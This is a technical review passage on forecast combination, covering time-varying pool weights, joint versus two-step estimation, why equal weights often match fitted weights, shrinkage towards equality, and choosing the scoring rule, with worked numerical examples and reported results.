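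This is because the rule scores each model separately, so it does not reward a model for doing well when the others do badly. An update for minimising the pool's own log score multiplies each weight by exp(η fⱼ(y)/p(y)), where p is the pooled density and η is a small step size, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. At the pool's optimum, the ratio fⱼ(y)/p(y) averages one for every component with positive weight, so the updates no longer move the weights in any direction on average. With two equally weighted models whose densities at the outcome are 0.4 and 0.1, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, and a step size of 0.1 raises the better model's weight from 0.50 to 0.53. A larger step size has the same effect as a shorter window.

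All these methods can react only to observed losses. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* deals with forecasts made H periods ahead, whose losses become known H periods later. If a model starts to fail at forecasting growth a year ahead, its weight cannot reflect this until a year after its first bad forecast. The loss recorded today may also change when the outcome data are revised.

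### Recent work on weights that change over time

Choosing α, η or the window length is itself an estimation problem, which Wu and Griffin address with two layers of weighting. The first layer produces 12 pools with discount factors from 1 down to 0.001, weighting each model by its discounted log score. The second layer weights the 12 pools by their own discounted log scores. This lets the speed of adaptation change, but the forecaster must still choose a discount factor for the second layer.

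Other work treats the weights as unobserved quantities that change over time. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (Luo, Kang and Luo, 2025) builds on a method in which hidden scores follow a random walk and a formula converts them into positive weights that sum to one. A particle filter simulates many possible paths of the scores and favours those that would have predicted the latest outcome well. The variance of the random walk controls how quickly the weights can change.

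Luo and colleagues add a term that raises the weight of models whose forecasts differ from the others'. They can calculate this term before the outcome is known, so the weights can change before a model fails. The idea resembles the disagreement term for kernel scores, where a forecast that differs from the others helps only if it is accurate enough. Luo and colleagues report better results than equal weights, Bayesian model averaging and the original hidden-process method for monthly oil prices and for US inflation and growth.

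*Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution* (2026) finds a smaller benefit from letting weights vary. It combines two types of model for each quantile, with weights based on recent performance. For one-month-ahead forecasts between 2008 and early 2025, the combinations' quantile loss at the 10% level was 1% to 13% lower than a benchmark model's. At the median and the 90% level, the loss differed from the benchmark's by at most about 1% in either direction. Combinations with fixed weights achieved most of the gain, and varying the weights brought only "incremental improvements".

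### Two-step and one-step estimation

So far the component forecasts have been fixed before anyone chose the weights. This is two-step estimation. If γⱼ denotes the parameters of component model j, the steps are

1. for each j, choose γ̃ⱼ to minimise Σ S(Fⱼ(γⱼ), y);
2. choose w̃ to minimise Σ S( C(F₁(γ̃₁), …, Fₖ(γ̃ₖ); w), y ).

One-step estimation chooses w and all the γⱼ together to minimise the loss of the combination. The component models may then forecast poorly by themselves, as long as they forecast well in combination.

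A process that Frazier and colleagues use in their simulations shows how large the difference can be. Each value is 0.4 times the previous value, minus 0.407 times the one before that, plus noise with variance 1. One component uses only the previous value, and the other uses only the one before. These are the limits under squared error:

| Forecast | Coefficient on the previous value | Coefficient on the one before | Expected squared error |
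|---|---|---|---|
| First component alone | 0.28 | – | 1.20 |
| Second component alone | – | −0.29 | 1.19 |
| Two-step, weights 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.14 | −0.15 | 1.13 |
| One-step | 0.40 | −0.41 | 1.00 |

In the two-step combination, the weights roughly halve coefficients that were already too small. One-step estimation can compensate by making the coefficients larger. With equal weights, they would be 0.80 and −0.81, and the two components would average to the true process. The first component alone would then forecast worse than a constant forecast of zero, with a squared error of 1.55 compared with 1.30.

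Any other weight strictly between 0 and 1 would give the same combined forecast if the coefficients adjusted to it, so one-step weights can't be used here to judge the quality of the components.

In this example, a much easier way to get the whole gain is to drop the requirement that the weights sum to one. Regressing the outcome on the two original forecasts then gives them weights of about 1.41 and 1.39, and the squared error falls to 1.00. This cannot be done with a linear pool, because its weights must sum to one.

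### Where the variability comes from

Zischke and colleagues prove two results about the expected loss of a combination whose parameters come from a sample of n outcomes. Call this expected loss L(w, γ), and let w* and γ* be the limits of the two-step estimates. Near those limits,

L(w̃, γ̃) ≈ L(w*, γ*) + (slope in w)(w̃ − w*) + (slope in γ)(γ̃ − γ*) + squared terms

At (γ*, w*), the combination's loss has zero slope in w, because w* minimises that loss given γ*. Its slope in γ is usually not zero, because γ* minimises the components' own losses instead. The estimation errors are of order 1/√n, so errors in γ usually change the loss by that order, while errors in w change it only through second-order terms, which are of order 1/n. At first order, then, all the variability in a two-step combination's performance comes from estimating the component models rather than the weights.

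To see the difference in size, suppose that

L ≈ L* + 0.5(γ̃ − γ*) + 2(w̃ − w*)²

With 100 outcomes and typical errors of 0.1 in both parameters, the error in the component parameter changes the loss by about 0.05 in either direction, and the error in the weight raises it by 0.02. With 10,000 outcomes and errors of 0.01, the effects are 0.005 and 0.0002.

Estimating weights can still do harm in small samples. The effect of the component parameter can be positive or negative and roughly averages out, whereas an error in the weight always raises the loss. A forecaster with twenty quarters of data should still worry about the terms of order 1/n. The result explains why performance differs from one sample to the next, but reveals little about how much estimating weights raises the loss on average.

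Zischke and colleagues checked the result by simulating 1,000 records of 500 to 2,000 outcomes each. They combined a model of the changing mean with a model of the changing variance. Replacing the estimated weight with its limit barely changed the average or the variance of the combination's performance, as long as they used the same score for fitting and evaluation.

### Why one-step estimation does better in the limit

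Zischke and colleagues also show that if the one-step and two-step estimates converge to different limits, the probability that the one-step combination has the lower expected loss tends to one as the sample grows. This is because the one-step estimates converge to the parameters that give the lowest expected loss the formula can reach, while the two-step estimates converge to parameters that are best for each component separately.

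One-step performance also varies less than two-step performance. All the slopes of L are zero at the one-step limit, so estimation error changes the expected loss by order 1/n. For two-step estimation, the change is of order 1/√n if the slope in γ is not zero. Zischke and colleagues leave open the case where the two limits coincide, which can happen if one component model is correct and gets all the weight, because joint fitting cannot improve on that model.

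Frazier and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the average loss in a later evaluation sample. If the limits again differ, the one-step combination has a lower average loss than the two-step combination with probability tending to one. It also beats equal weights on separately fitted components. The theorem covers point forecasts as well as distributions.

### Two tests on stock returns

Both groups of researchers tested joint fitting on daily returns of the S&P 500, using a linear pool of two models and the log score. Zischke and colleagues deliberately used the two simple models from their simulation, fitted the pool to 7,306 days and evaluated it on the 1,259 trading days from 2017 to 2021. The average loss was −3.289 with one-step (joint) estimation and −3.186 with two-step estimation, so the one-step pool's density at the outcome was about 11% higher in geometric mean. In the first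 half of 2020, when the pandemic made returns unusually volatile, it was about 41% higher.

Better components leave less room for improvement. Frazier and colleagues returned to two of the models in Geweke and Amisano's study, EGARCH and t-GARCH. They fitted all the parameters once, on 3,783 days from 1990 to 2004, and then forecast the 3,772 trading days from 2005 to 2019. These are the average log scores, written as losses:

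| Pool | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, components fitted separately | −3.3481 |
| Two-step, fitted weights | −3.3459 |
| One-step | −3.3596 |

Their paper describes these averages as scores on the training sample. But fitted weights cannot do worse than equal weights on the data used to fit them, so the scores almost certainly come from the later period.

Fitting only the weights (the two-step pool) made the forecasts slightly worse than using equal weights, while fitting everything together (the one-step pool) improved them. The geometric mean of the density at the outcome was about 1.4% higher for the one-step pool than for the two-step pool. This gain is small, but about twice the daily gain Geweke and Amisano got from pooling six models instead of using the best one.

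Frazier and colleagues also tested whether each benchmark was at least as good as an alternative:

| Benchmark | Alternative | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Two-step | 0.8251 |
| Equal weights | One-step | 0.00005675 |
| Two-step | One-step | 6.935 × 10⁻¹² |

The data therefore give no reason to prefer two-step weights to equal weights, although the standard test has little power for this comparison. They strongly favour the one-step pool over both. All three tests use a single split of the data. Most forecasters would also refit their models at some point in fifteen years. Frazier and colleagues kept the parameters fixed to make it easier to separate the effect of estimation error from ordinary variation in the outcomes.

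### When joint fitting is not worth it or not possible

The most obvious obstacle to joint estimation is computation. With fixed components, finding the weights of a linear pool is a convex problem that takes a computer a fraction of a second. Estimating the component parameters as well makes the problem larger and usually non-convex, so a search can stop at a local minimum. The two-step estimates are a sensible starting point for the search.

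Overfitting is a bigger concern in short records, and one-step estimation lacks the protection of held-out forecasts because it fits the components and the weights to the same outcomes. As a rough guide for the log score, each parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the expected loss on new data. A pool of EGARCH and t-GARCH has about ten parameters, so the added loss is about 0.001 with 3,783 days, far below the gain of 0.0137. With 40 quarterly outcomes it would be about 0.13, which few improvements in fit could offset. The theorems apply to large samples, so they do not guarantee that one-step estimation will do better with 40 outcomes.

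Many components have no parameters that the person combining them can change. Survey respondents and weather centres will not change their methods to suit one user's combination. In the US flu contest, each team submits only 23 quantiles per forecast, so the organisers have no model to refit. One-step estimation is impossible with such forecasts alone, but the combination formula can still adjust for each component's bias or spread. Fitting those few adjustment parameters together with the weights can recover part of the benefit of one-step estimation. In the example with two lagged values, removing the constraints on the weights recovered all of it.

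## Why fitted weights often fail to beat equal weights

Fitted weights minimise the loss on the past sample, yet a plain average of the forecasts often does as well or better on new outcomes. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, quote their description of it as the "repeated finding that simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods". We can explain much of the puzzle by comparing what the best weights would gain over equal ones with what we lose by estimating them.

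### The evidence on both sides

Wang and colleagues review many cases in which the simple average was competitive. In 2013 Genre and co-authors tried various combination schemes on forecasts of output growth and unemployment, and few beat the simple average. In the M4 forecasting competition, which covered 100,000 series, an equal-weight combination came third for the yearly series.

But the method that came second overall in the same competition used fitted weights. It learned from the whole collection of series how to weight nine models according to 42 features of each series. Fitted weights also clearly beat equal weights for the Swiss wind forecasts and for the European survey's inflation distributions.

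Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, provide recent numbers for point forecasts. Their first dataset consists of competition entries that forecast Walmart's daily sales, with 21 days for fitting the weights and seven for evaluation. The second is the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to mid-2025. They compare three ways of fitting weights:

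- inverse-variance weights, which need one error variance per forecaster;
- common-correlation weights, which add a single correlation shared by all pairs;
- ridge regression, which estimates every weight freely but penalises large ones.

These are the changes in root mean squared error relative to equal weights, so negative numbers favour fitting:

| Data | Inverse variance | Common correlation | Ridge regression |
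|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart sales, 5 forecasts | −0.2% | +0.8% | +24% |
| Walmart sales, 15 forecasts | −1.0% | −2.3% | +166% |
| Walmart sales, 50 forecasts | −1.7% | −4.2% | +115% |
| US output growth | +0.3% | +0.5% | +72% |
| Change in US unemployment | −4.2% | +0.4% | +67% |
| US inflation | +3.7% | +2.2% | +43% |

The simpler schemes mostly improved the forecasts for Walmart but mostly worsened them for the survey. Su and colleagues suggest that past performance is a poorer guide in the survey because its members join and leave. Ridge regression was far worse than equal weights in every row.

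### When fitting pays

Take two unbiased forecasts again, and let D be the variance of the difference between them. Missing the best weight w* by a distance d raises the expected squared error by Dd². For a weight estimated from n independent outcomes with normal errors, d² averages about σ²/(nD), where σ² is the error variance at the best weights, so

cost of fitting ≈ D · σ²/(nD) = σ²/n

Because D cancels, noisy weights on similar forecasts do little harm. K forecasts whose weights sum to one have K − 1 free weights, and estimating them increases the expected loss by about (K − 1)σ²/n.

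Equal weights avoid this cost but give up

G = D(w* − ½)² = (σ₂² − σ₁²)² / (4D)

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the two error variances. Fitting therefore pays when G exceeds σ²/n. Writing σ₁₂ for the covariance, that means

n > 4(σ₁²σ₂² − σ₁₂²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)²

With error variances 1 and 2 and covariance 0.5, the gain is 0.125, so fitting pays after about 7 outcomes. If the variances are 1.4 and 1.6 with the same covariance, the best weights are 0.55 and 0.45, the gain is only 0.005, and it takes about 199 outcomes. (For normal errors the exact cost is (K − 1)σ²/(n − K), which moves the thresholds to 9 and 201.)

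The break-even number depends heavily on the gap in accuracy:

| Excess error variance of the worse forecast | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 440 | 330 | 84 |
| 25% | 80 | 60 | 15 |
| 50% | 24 | 18 | 5 |

The last two numbers in the right-hand column assume that the worse forecast can have a negative weight. Without negative weights, the gain is smaller, and fitted weights need a longer past sample to beat equal weights.

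The number of past outcomes needed for fitted weights to beat equal weights rises quickly as forecasters are added. If the best weights on 20 forecasters would give an expected loss of σ², and equal weights a loss 10% higher, fitted weights do better only after 190 outcomes, or nearly 48 years of quarterly data. The M4 runner-up avoided this problem by learning one weighting rule from a huge number of series, so estimation error added very little to the loss on each series.

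A non-negativity constraint also reduces the loss from estimating weights, because weights that stay at zero add no noise. This probably explains how the European survey's pool of 63 participants beat equal weights for inflation with only about twenty quarters of data. The formula would have predicted a large loss for that many free weights.

### How much estimation error explains

Smith and Wallis argued in 2009 that estimation error alone explains why fitted weights often fail to beat equal weights. In the case they analysed, equal weights are the best weights, so fitting can only add error. Frazier and colleagues restate the result as the fitted combination's mean squared error exceeding that of the equal-weight combination by roughly the average squared gap between the two combined forecasts. With two error variances of 1.5, a covariance of 0.5 and 50 outcomes, the excess is about 2%.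 Smith and Wallis wrote that the effect is "not large, nevertheless it explains the forecast combination puzzle".

In 2016 Claeskens and co-authors treated the weights as random from the start. Wang and colleagues explain that a combination of unbiased forecasts can then be biased. Suppose two forecasts are unbiased, and forecast 1 is one unit above forecast 2 half the time and one unit below it the other half. If the weight on forecast 1 is 0.9 when it is above and 0.6 when it is below, the combination is too high by (0.9 − 0.6)/2 = 0.15 on average. This can happen if the same past outcomes influence both the weights and the forecasts.

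Random weights also add variance to the combined forecast, sometimes so much that it is less accurate than a single forecast. In the example with variances 1 and 2, weights fitted on five outcomes give an expected squared error of 1.17, compared with 1.0 for forecast 1 alone.

If estimation error is responsible, fitted weights should do worst when there are nearly as many weights as outcomes. The Walmart data confirm this. Here is the scaled root mean squared error of ridge regression, fitted on 21 days:

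| Forecasts combined | Ridge regression | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.430 | 0.348 |
| 10 | 0.560 | 0.353 |
| 15 | 0.935 | 0.351 |
| 20 | 2.314 | 0.354 |
| 50 | 0.788 | 0.368 |

The error peaks at 20 forecasts, where the exact formula, which has n − K in the denominator, also predicts a very large error. With 50 forecasts, infinitely many sets of weights fit the 21 days perfectly. The penalty then selects a set with small weights, which limits the error.

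Estimation error cannot explain every failure. In Frazier and colleagues' test on stock returns, fitting one weight worsened the average log score by 0.0022, although the error from estimating it on 3,783 days should worsen it by only about 1/(2 × 3,783) = 0.0001. Chance alone could explain the difference, since the reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.0024. The relative quality of the two models may also have changed after the estimation period.

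### Best weights that are nearly equal

Fitted weights fail to beat equal weights when the loss from estimation error is at least as large as the gain the best weights would bring over equal weights. Elliott derived bounds on this gain in 2011 and, according to Wang and colleagues, found that it is often too small to offset the error.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* that, under squared error, equal weights are best if and only if every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum. This follows from the equal-covariance condition for the best weights, because under equal weights a forecast's covariance with the combined error is its row sum divided by K.

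The forecasts need not be equally accurate. Three forecasts with error variances 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 satisfy the condition if the covariance is 0.7 between the first and second, 0.5 between the first and third, and 0.3 between the second and third. The least accurate forecast gets a third of the weight because it has the least in common with the others, as in the corresponding condition for kernel scores.

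The airline example that Bates and Granger took from Barnard comes very close to this. Liu and Vasnev reprint the errors of two forecasts of monthly passenger miles in 1953. The mean squared errors are 196 and 188 for the two forecasts and 149.98 for their simple average. The best weights in hindsight, 0.475 and 0.525, lower the error only to 149.87. If these were the true best weights, fitted weights would start to beat equal weights only after about 1,400 months of data, which is more than a century.

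A much larger improvement was possible with the same data. The errors of the average have an autocorrelation of about 0.54, so a forecast that was too low one month was usually too low the next. Liu and Vasnev add half of the latest error to the next combined forecast, which cuts the mean squared error from 150 to 103. The choice of 0.5 involves some hindsight, because it is close to the autocorrelation of these same errors. But they also find 0.5 a robust starting point for the US survey, although the benefit largely disappears for forecasts four quarters ahead.

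Autocorrelation also makes fitted weights noisier. If the combined error and the difference between the forecasts are independent of each other, and both have an autocorrelation of 0.5 that decays geometrically, the extra loss from fitting the weights rises by two thirds. Liu and Vasnev therefore also estimate the weights and the correction together. In the US survey, correction made poorly performing fitted weights competitive. This fits their theoretical result that an ideal correction, using all available information, would give the same forecast whatever the initial weights.

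In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) trained a neural network on simulated series, each a weighted average of two standard types of time-series process with common shocks. The network learned to forecast such mixtures directly, without fitting two models and then estimating weights. They compared it with an equal-weight average of two networks, one trained on each type. On real data, the mixture network had the lower error for 48% to 59% of the series across datasets, and for just over 50% in the two M4 datasets. These percentages don't measure the size of the improvement, but they suggest that even a very well-trained combination has little advantage over equal weights here.

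### Tests that rarely detect the difference

Showing that fitted weights are better takes far more data than benefiting from them. In the example with variances 1 and 2, suppose we already know the best weight is 0.75 and want to show that it beats equal weights. With normal errors, the difference in squared error averages 0.125 per outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.68. An 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level therefore requires an evaluation sample of about 185 outcomes, although fewer than ten are enough for fitted weights to beat equal weights on average. With variances 1.4 and 1.6, the evaluation sample must have about 4,900 outcomes.

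Frazier and colleagues argue that the standard test is even weaker than this. They compare a benchmark with fixed weights against a combination with fitted weights, using the same estimated component models for both. The null hypothesis is that the benchmark is at least as good. Their theorem describes what happens as the total sample size T grows and the fixed weights move closer to the best ones:

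- If the distance shrinks more slowly than T^(−1/4), the test detects the difference with probability tending to one.
- If it shrinks at exactly the rate T^(−1/4), the test can reject too often or too rarely, depending on the distance.
- If it shrinks faster, the probability of rejection tends to zero.

The exponent of −1/4 arises because the loss is flat near its minimum. Weights at a distance δ from the best ones raise the expected loss by an amount proportional to δ², while the sampling error is of order 1/√T. For the difference in loss to exceed the sampling error, δ must be larger than T^(−1/4), which is 0.18 for T = 1,000. Estimated weights typically miss the best ones by an amount of order T^(−1/2), or 0.03.

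The result depends on dividing by a standard error that stays of order 1/√T even when the two combinations are nearly identical. A standard error calculated from the loss differences would shrink as the combinations became more similar, so the test would have more power than the theorem implies. In the calculation above, bringing the best weights five times closer to equality raised the required sample about 26-fold, whereas the theorem's rate implies a 625-fold increase.

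Frazier and colleagues also propose a corrected test, which multiplies the average loss difference by the number of evaluation outcomes instead of its square root. The limiting distribution then involves sums of squared normal variables and has no standard table, so they simulate the critical value for each application. They checked both tests on variants of the earlier example with two lagged values. Half of each record served for estimation and half for evaluation. These are the rejection rates at a nominal level of 5%:

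| Record length | Standard test, squared error | Corrected test, squared error | Standard test, log score | Corrected test, log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Equal weights are best* | | | | |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| 5,000 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| *Equal weights are not best* | | | | |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 30.4% | 0.0% | 36.7% |
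| 5,000 | 1.0% | 65.5% | 0.0% | 68.7% |

The standard test almost never rejects the null hypothesis, whether or not it is true. However, the difference in the lower half of the table is tiny. Under squared error, the best weights for that process are about 0.42 and 0.58, and equal weights raise the expected loss by only 0.2%. By the break-even formula, fitted weights would start to beat equal weights after roughly 530 outcomes. A record of 1,000 leaves only 500 for estimation, so a forecaster who kept equal weights would have lost nothing.

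The standard test also has low power for larger differences. When the best weight was 0.25, it favoured fitted over equal weights in fewer than half of the simulated records at every sample size below 1,000.

Weak tests explain why researchers seldom report a significant advantage for fitted weights, but not why equal weights often have the lower average loss, since a test does not affect the losses it compares. The lower loss must come from estimation error, near-equal weights or a changing environment. Frazier and colleagues' remedy is to fit the components and weights together, which avoids the problem by improving the combination.

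### Why a second-order cost can decide the comparison

Claeskens and co-authors attribute the puzzle to errors in the weights, while Zischke and colleagues proved that, to first order, such errors do not add to the variability of a combination's performance. Wang and colleagues describe these two explanations as conflicting, but both can be right because they concern different quantities.

Errors in the component models dominate that variability, but they affect the fitted and equal-weight combinations almost alike, since both use the same components. The luck of the evaluation sample is also largely common to both. These effects mostly cancel when we subtract one loss from the other, leaving

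expected advantage of fitting ≈ G − (K − 1)σ²/n

The loss in accuracy from estimating the weights is of order 1/n, so in a long record it is negligible compared with a fixed gain G. But if the best weights differ from equal weights by an amount of order 1/√n, G is also of order 1/n, comparable to the loss.

With error variances of 1.4 and 1.6 and weights fitted to 100 outcomes, estimating the weights adds 0.010 to the expected squared error, while optimal weights would reduce it by only 0.005. Fitted weights therefore do worse than equal weights by 0.005, or half a percent. This difference is too small to detect in a single evaluation over 100 outcomes, where the average squared error has a standard error of about 0.14, but it puts equal weights ahead on average when researchers repeat the comparison across many datasets.

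### Shrinking the weights towards equality

A forecaster does not have to choose between fitted and equal weights. Shrinkage adds a penalty to the summed loss for moving away from equality:

Σ ℓₜ(w) + λ Σ (wᵢ − 1/K)²

The first sum runs over the n past outcomes and the second over the K forecasts. With λ = 0 we get the fitted weights, and as λ grows the weights approach 1/K. For two forecasts under squared error, the solution is a weighted average of the two:

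w = s·ŵ + (1 − s)·½, with s = nD/(nD + 2λ)

If C is the cost of fitting and G the gain from the best weights, this compromise has an expected loss of s²C + (1 − s)²G above the minimum. The best share for the fitted weights is

s = G/(G + C) = n/(n + n*)

where n* is the break-even number of outcomes. With n* = 7, a record of 50 outcomes justifies moving 88% of the way to the fitted weights. With n* = 199, it justifies only 20%. These are the expected losses above the minimum:

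| Error variances | Outcomes | Fitted weights | Equal weights | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 1 and 2 | 50 | 0.018 | 0.125 | 0.015 |
| 1.4 and 1.6 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 1.4 and 1.6 | 199 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

The ideal compromise is better than both alternatives in every row, and it helps most near the break-even point. When the best weights are nearly equal, there is almost nothing to gain over equal weights, so the compromise mainly limits the error from fitting.

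The same idea works for whole distributions. Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2023) added various penalties when estimating density combinations. According to Wang and colleagues, the best amount of regularisation tended to move probability from the centre of the distribution into both tails, which corrected overconfidence. Diebold and Shin had earlier proposed a two-step version for point forecasts, which drops some forecasters and then shrinks the weights of the rest towards equality.

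For the log score, a convenient penalty is −λ Σ (1/K) log wᵢ, which becomes infinite if any weight reaches zero. It has the same effect as adding λ imaginary outcomes, split equally among the components, with the source of each one known. In the earlier example with ten outcomes, two imaginary outcomes reduce the fitted weight on model A from 0.77 to 0.65, and ten reduce it to 0.56. Each imaginary outcome affects the weight more than a real one because we never know for certain which component a real outcome came from.

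### Choosing the penalty

The best penalty depends on G, which is unknown. We have to choose the penalty using outcomes that were not used to fit the weights, because minimising the loss on the outcomes used to fit them would always select no penalty.

Feng and colleagues fit the weights on one period and use the next to choose how far to shrink them towards equal weights. They treat the fitted combination and the simple average as two forecasts and find the mixture with the lowest squared error in the second period. As in the two-forecast problem, the mixing weight has a closed form, and they limit it to between 0 and 1. This step adds only one parameter, however many forecasts there are.

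The method was applied to the return on US stocks in excess of Treasury bills from 1996 to 2019, combining forecasts from 13 predictors. One month ahead, it gave the forecasts nearly equal weights. It beat the historical average return in every split of the sample, by up to 5.41% in squared error, even when fitted and equal weights each did worse than that average. No method dominated at three and six months. At 12 and 24 months, versions of fitted weights did best.

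There is little evidence for the long-horizon results, because 24 years contain only twelve non-overlapping two-year returns. The overall gains also shrank when Feng and colleagues extended the data to the end of 2024.

Rolling validation is a more general way to choose a penalty. Su and colleagues use it as follows:

1. For each candidate λ, calculate the weights from a window of past data and forecast the next period.
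2. Move the window forward one period at a time, recording the error each time.
3. Keep the λ with the lowest average error.

For the Walmart data, they use 14-day windows and validate on the following seven days. For the US survey, they use eight-quarter windows and validate on eight quarters. Both validation samples are small, but they are used to choose only one number.

Their own method differs from ordinary shrinkage in what it penalises. Past accuracy enters through a set of prior weights, calculated from past error variances and a common correlation, and the penalty pulls the weights towards these instead of towards equality. The main term does not contain past losses at all. It is

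Σ wᵢ²(μᵢ − μ̄)²

or its logarithm, where μᵢ is forecaster i's current forecast and μ̄ is the average of the current forecasts. Minimising this term alone gives each forecaster a weight inversely proportional to her squared distance from the average. For forecasts of 100, 102 and 107, the weights would be 0.09, 0.85 and 0.05, so the combination would almost ignore the outer two. The penalty stops a forecaster with a good record from losing most of her weight merely because she disagrees with the others.

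The method's root mean squared error, averaged over six variants, was 2.3% to 6.2% lower than that of equal weights for Walmart sales. For the US survey, the reduction was 4.1% for output growth, 5.7% for the change in unemployment and 2.5% for inflation, although the result for output growth was only marginally significant. Trimming extreme forecasts without using any past data barely changed the accuracy of the simple average, so the method's treatment of outliers probably does not fully explain its success. The Walmart evidence covers a single week of sales, and the unemployment result probably depends heavily on a few quarters during the pandemic.

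## Choosing the loss function

The natural choice is to fit the weights with the loss that will be used to evaluate the forecasts. As the past sample grows, the fitted weights converge to those with the lowest expected value of that loss. In a short sample, however, another loss can work better if it makes the weights less noisy, even though they converge to slightly wrong values.

### What matching gains and what it costs

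The two weather forecasters from the earlier example make the trade-off concrete. The limiting weight on forecaster A is 0.95 under the Brier score and 0.69 under the log score. Suppose a user's losses follow the Brier score and she has n days of data. If we ignore the limits on the weights, her expected Brier score exceeds the lowest possible value by roughly

0.32/n if she fits with the Brier score

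0.0091 + 0.14/n if she fits with the log score

Fitting with the log score gives a less noisy weight but leaves an excess loss of 0.0091 that does not shrink as the sample size n grows. The Brier score is the better choice once n exceeds about 20.

If a pool could reproduce the true probabilities, the permanent excess loss from estimating its weights with the log score would vanish. The log score would then be the better choice for any long record, even for a user who cares only about the Brier score. The case for estimating the weights with the score the user cares about therefore depends on how far apart the two scores' limiting weights are.

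### Simulations with matched and unmatched losses

Martin and colleagues tested the rule with six scores: the log score, the CRPS and four censored scores, which measure accuracy only in the lowest 10% or 20% of outcomes or in the highest 20% or 10%. Their first experiment used a single model of a simulated financial return. The true process has heavy-tailed shocks, from a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and a slowly changing variance. The model has normal shocks and a simpler variance. They fitted it with each score on at least 1,000 outcomes and evaluated it on 5,000 later ones:

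| Model fitted with | Log score | CRPS | Lowest 10% | Highest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 2.335 | 1.248 | 0.568 | 0.574 |
| CRPS | 2.452 | 1.233 | 0.625 | 0.654 |
| Censored score, lowest 10% | 2.752 | 2.120 | 0.520 | 0.960 |
| Censored score, highest 10% | 2.736 | 2.093 | 0.957 | 0.513 |

A combination fitted by minimising a particular score does best on that score. Fitting to the lowest 10% improves the score there from 0.568 to 0.520, but makes the fit in the right tail much worse. A normal density falls too fast in the tail, and a larger variance slows the fall. The mean must then also rise to keep the probability of the left tail about right, which makes the right tail far too heavy.

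Martin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the model's mean fixed at zero, so it could no longer make this adjustment. The focused score's advantage in the left tail almost vanished, with 0.565 against 0.568 for the log score. Fitting to the opposite tail did no worse, at 0.564. When the mean was free again but the shocks were nearly normal (30 degrees of freedom), the focused score gave 0.524 and the log score 0.525. A focused score therefore helps only if the model is wrong in the region and has a parameter that can correct the error there.

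Their second experiment used a linear pool. The outcome depends on its previous value and on the previous shock. One component ignores the past, another uses the previous value, and the third uses the previous shock. All three are normal. For each score, they fitted the components on 1,000 outcomes and the weights on the next 50, then moved the window forward. These are the results with skewed shocks, which no component can reproduce:

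| Pool fitted with | Log score | CRPS | Lowest 10% | Lowest 20% | Highest 20% | Highest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 1.479 | 0.472 | 0.313 | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.207 |
| CRPS | 1.502 | 0.528 | 0.348 | 0.563 | 0.363 | 0.198 |
| Lowest 10% | 1.703 | 0.585 | 0.300 | 0.525 | 0.529 | 0.319 |
| Lowest 20% | 1.605 | 0.519 | 0.297 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.275 |
| Highest 20% | 1.772 | 0.494 | 0.557 | 0.824 | 0.347 | 0.191 |
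| Highest 10% | 2.319 | 0.580 | 0.863 | 1.246 | 0.358 | 0.191 |

Fitting the weights with a tail score mostly gave better results in the tail that score targets than fitting with the log score, by 0.01 to 0.03. But fitting with the log score gave a better CRPS than fitting with the CRPS itself, at 0.472 against 0.528. With normal or Student's t shocks, fitting with the log score was best by all six measures.

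The CRPS column is hard to believe, though. No forecast based on the past can have an expected CRPS below half the average distance between two independent shocks. That minimum is 0.51 for these skewed shocks and 0.56 for standard normal ones, yet the pools fitted with the log score have reported values of 0.472 and 0.500. With 5,000 outcomes, these gaps are too large to be due to chance. The CRPS calculation for the pools probably contains an error or a crude approximation, so the result is weak evidence against fitting with the CRPS.

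The short window for the weights also matters, because its fifty outcomes contain about five from any 10% tail, which is very little data for choosing two free weights. The components were also refitted with each score, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

On real data, fitting with the score used for evaluation gave better results. Martin and colleagues pooled three models of daily S&P 500 returns and evaluated them on 3,560 days between 2006 and 2020. Quantile loss at the 10% level was 0.211 when they fitted with that loss and 0.239 when they fitted with the log score. Fitting to the lowest 10% of returns improved the score there from 0.366 to 0.348. The improvement was four times as large, from 0.475 to 0.403, for the crudest component on its own, a normal distribution with constant variance. The pool improved less because pooling had already corrected part of the misspecification.

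### How much one outlier matters

The log score increases without limit as the density at the outcome approaches zero, so one unexpected outcome can move the estimate. In the earlier example with ten outcomes, the fitted weight on model A was 0.767. Adding an eleventh outcome, to which model A gave a density of 0.0001 and model B gave 0.01, lowers that weight to 0.574.

That is a large change, but it is close to the largest that one outcome could cause here. If A had given the eleventh outcome a density of zero, its weight would have fallen only to 0.571. If both models had given it a density of 0.0001, A's weight would have stayed at 0.767, because only the ratio of the two densities affects the weights. The effect is also smaller in a longer record. With 100 outcomes in the same pattern plus the outlier, A's weight is 0.74.

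The CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the distance between the forecast and the outcome. For a standard normal forecast, moving the outcome from 3 to 6 raises the CRPS from 2.4 to 5.4 and the log score from 5.4 to 18.9. This is why forecasters often call the CRPS more robust. For pool weights, however, the difference can be small.

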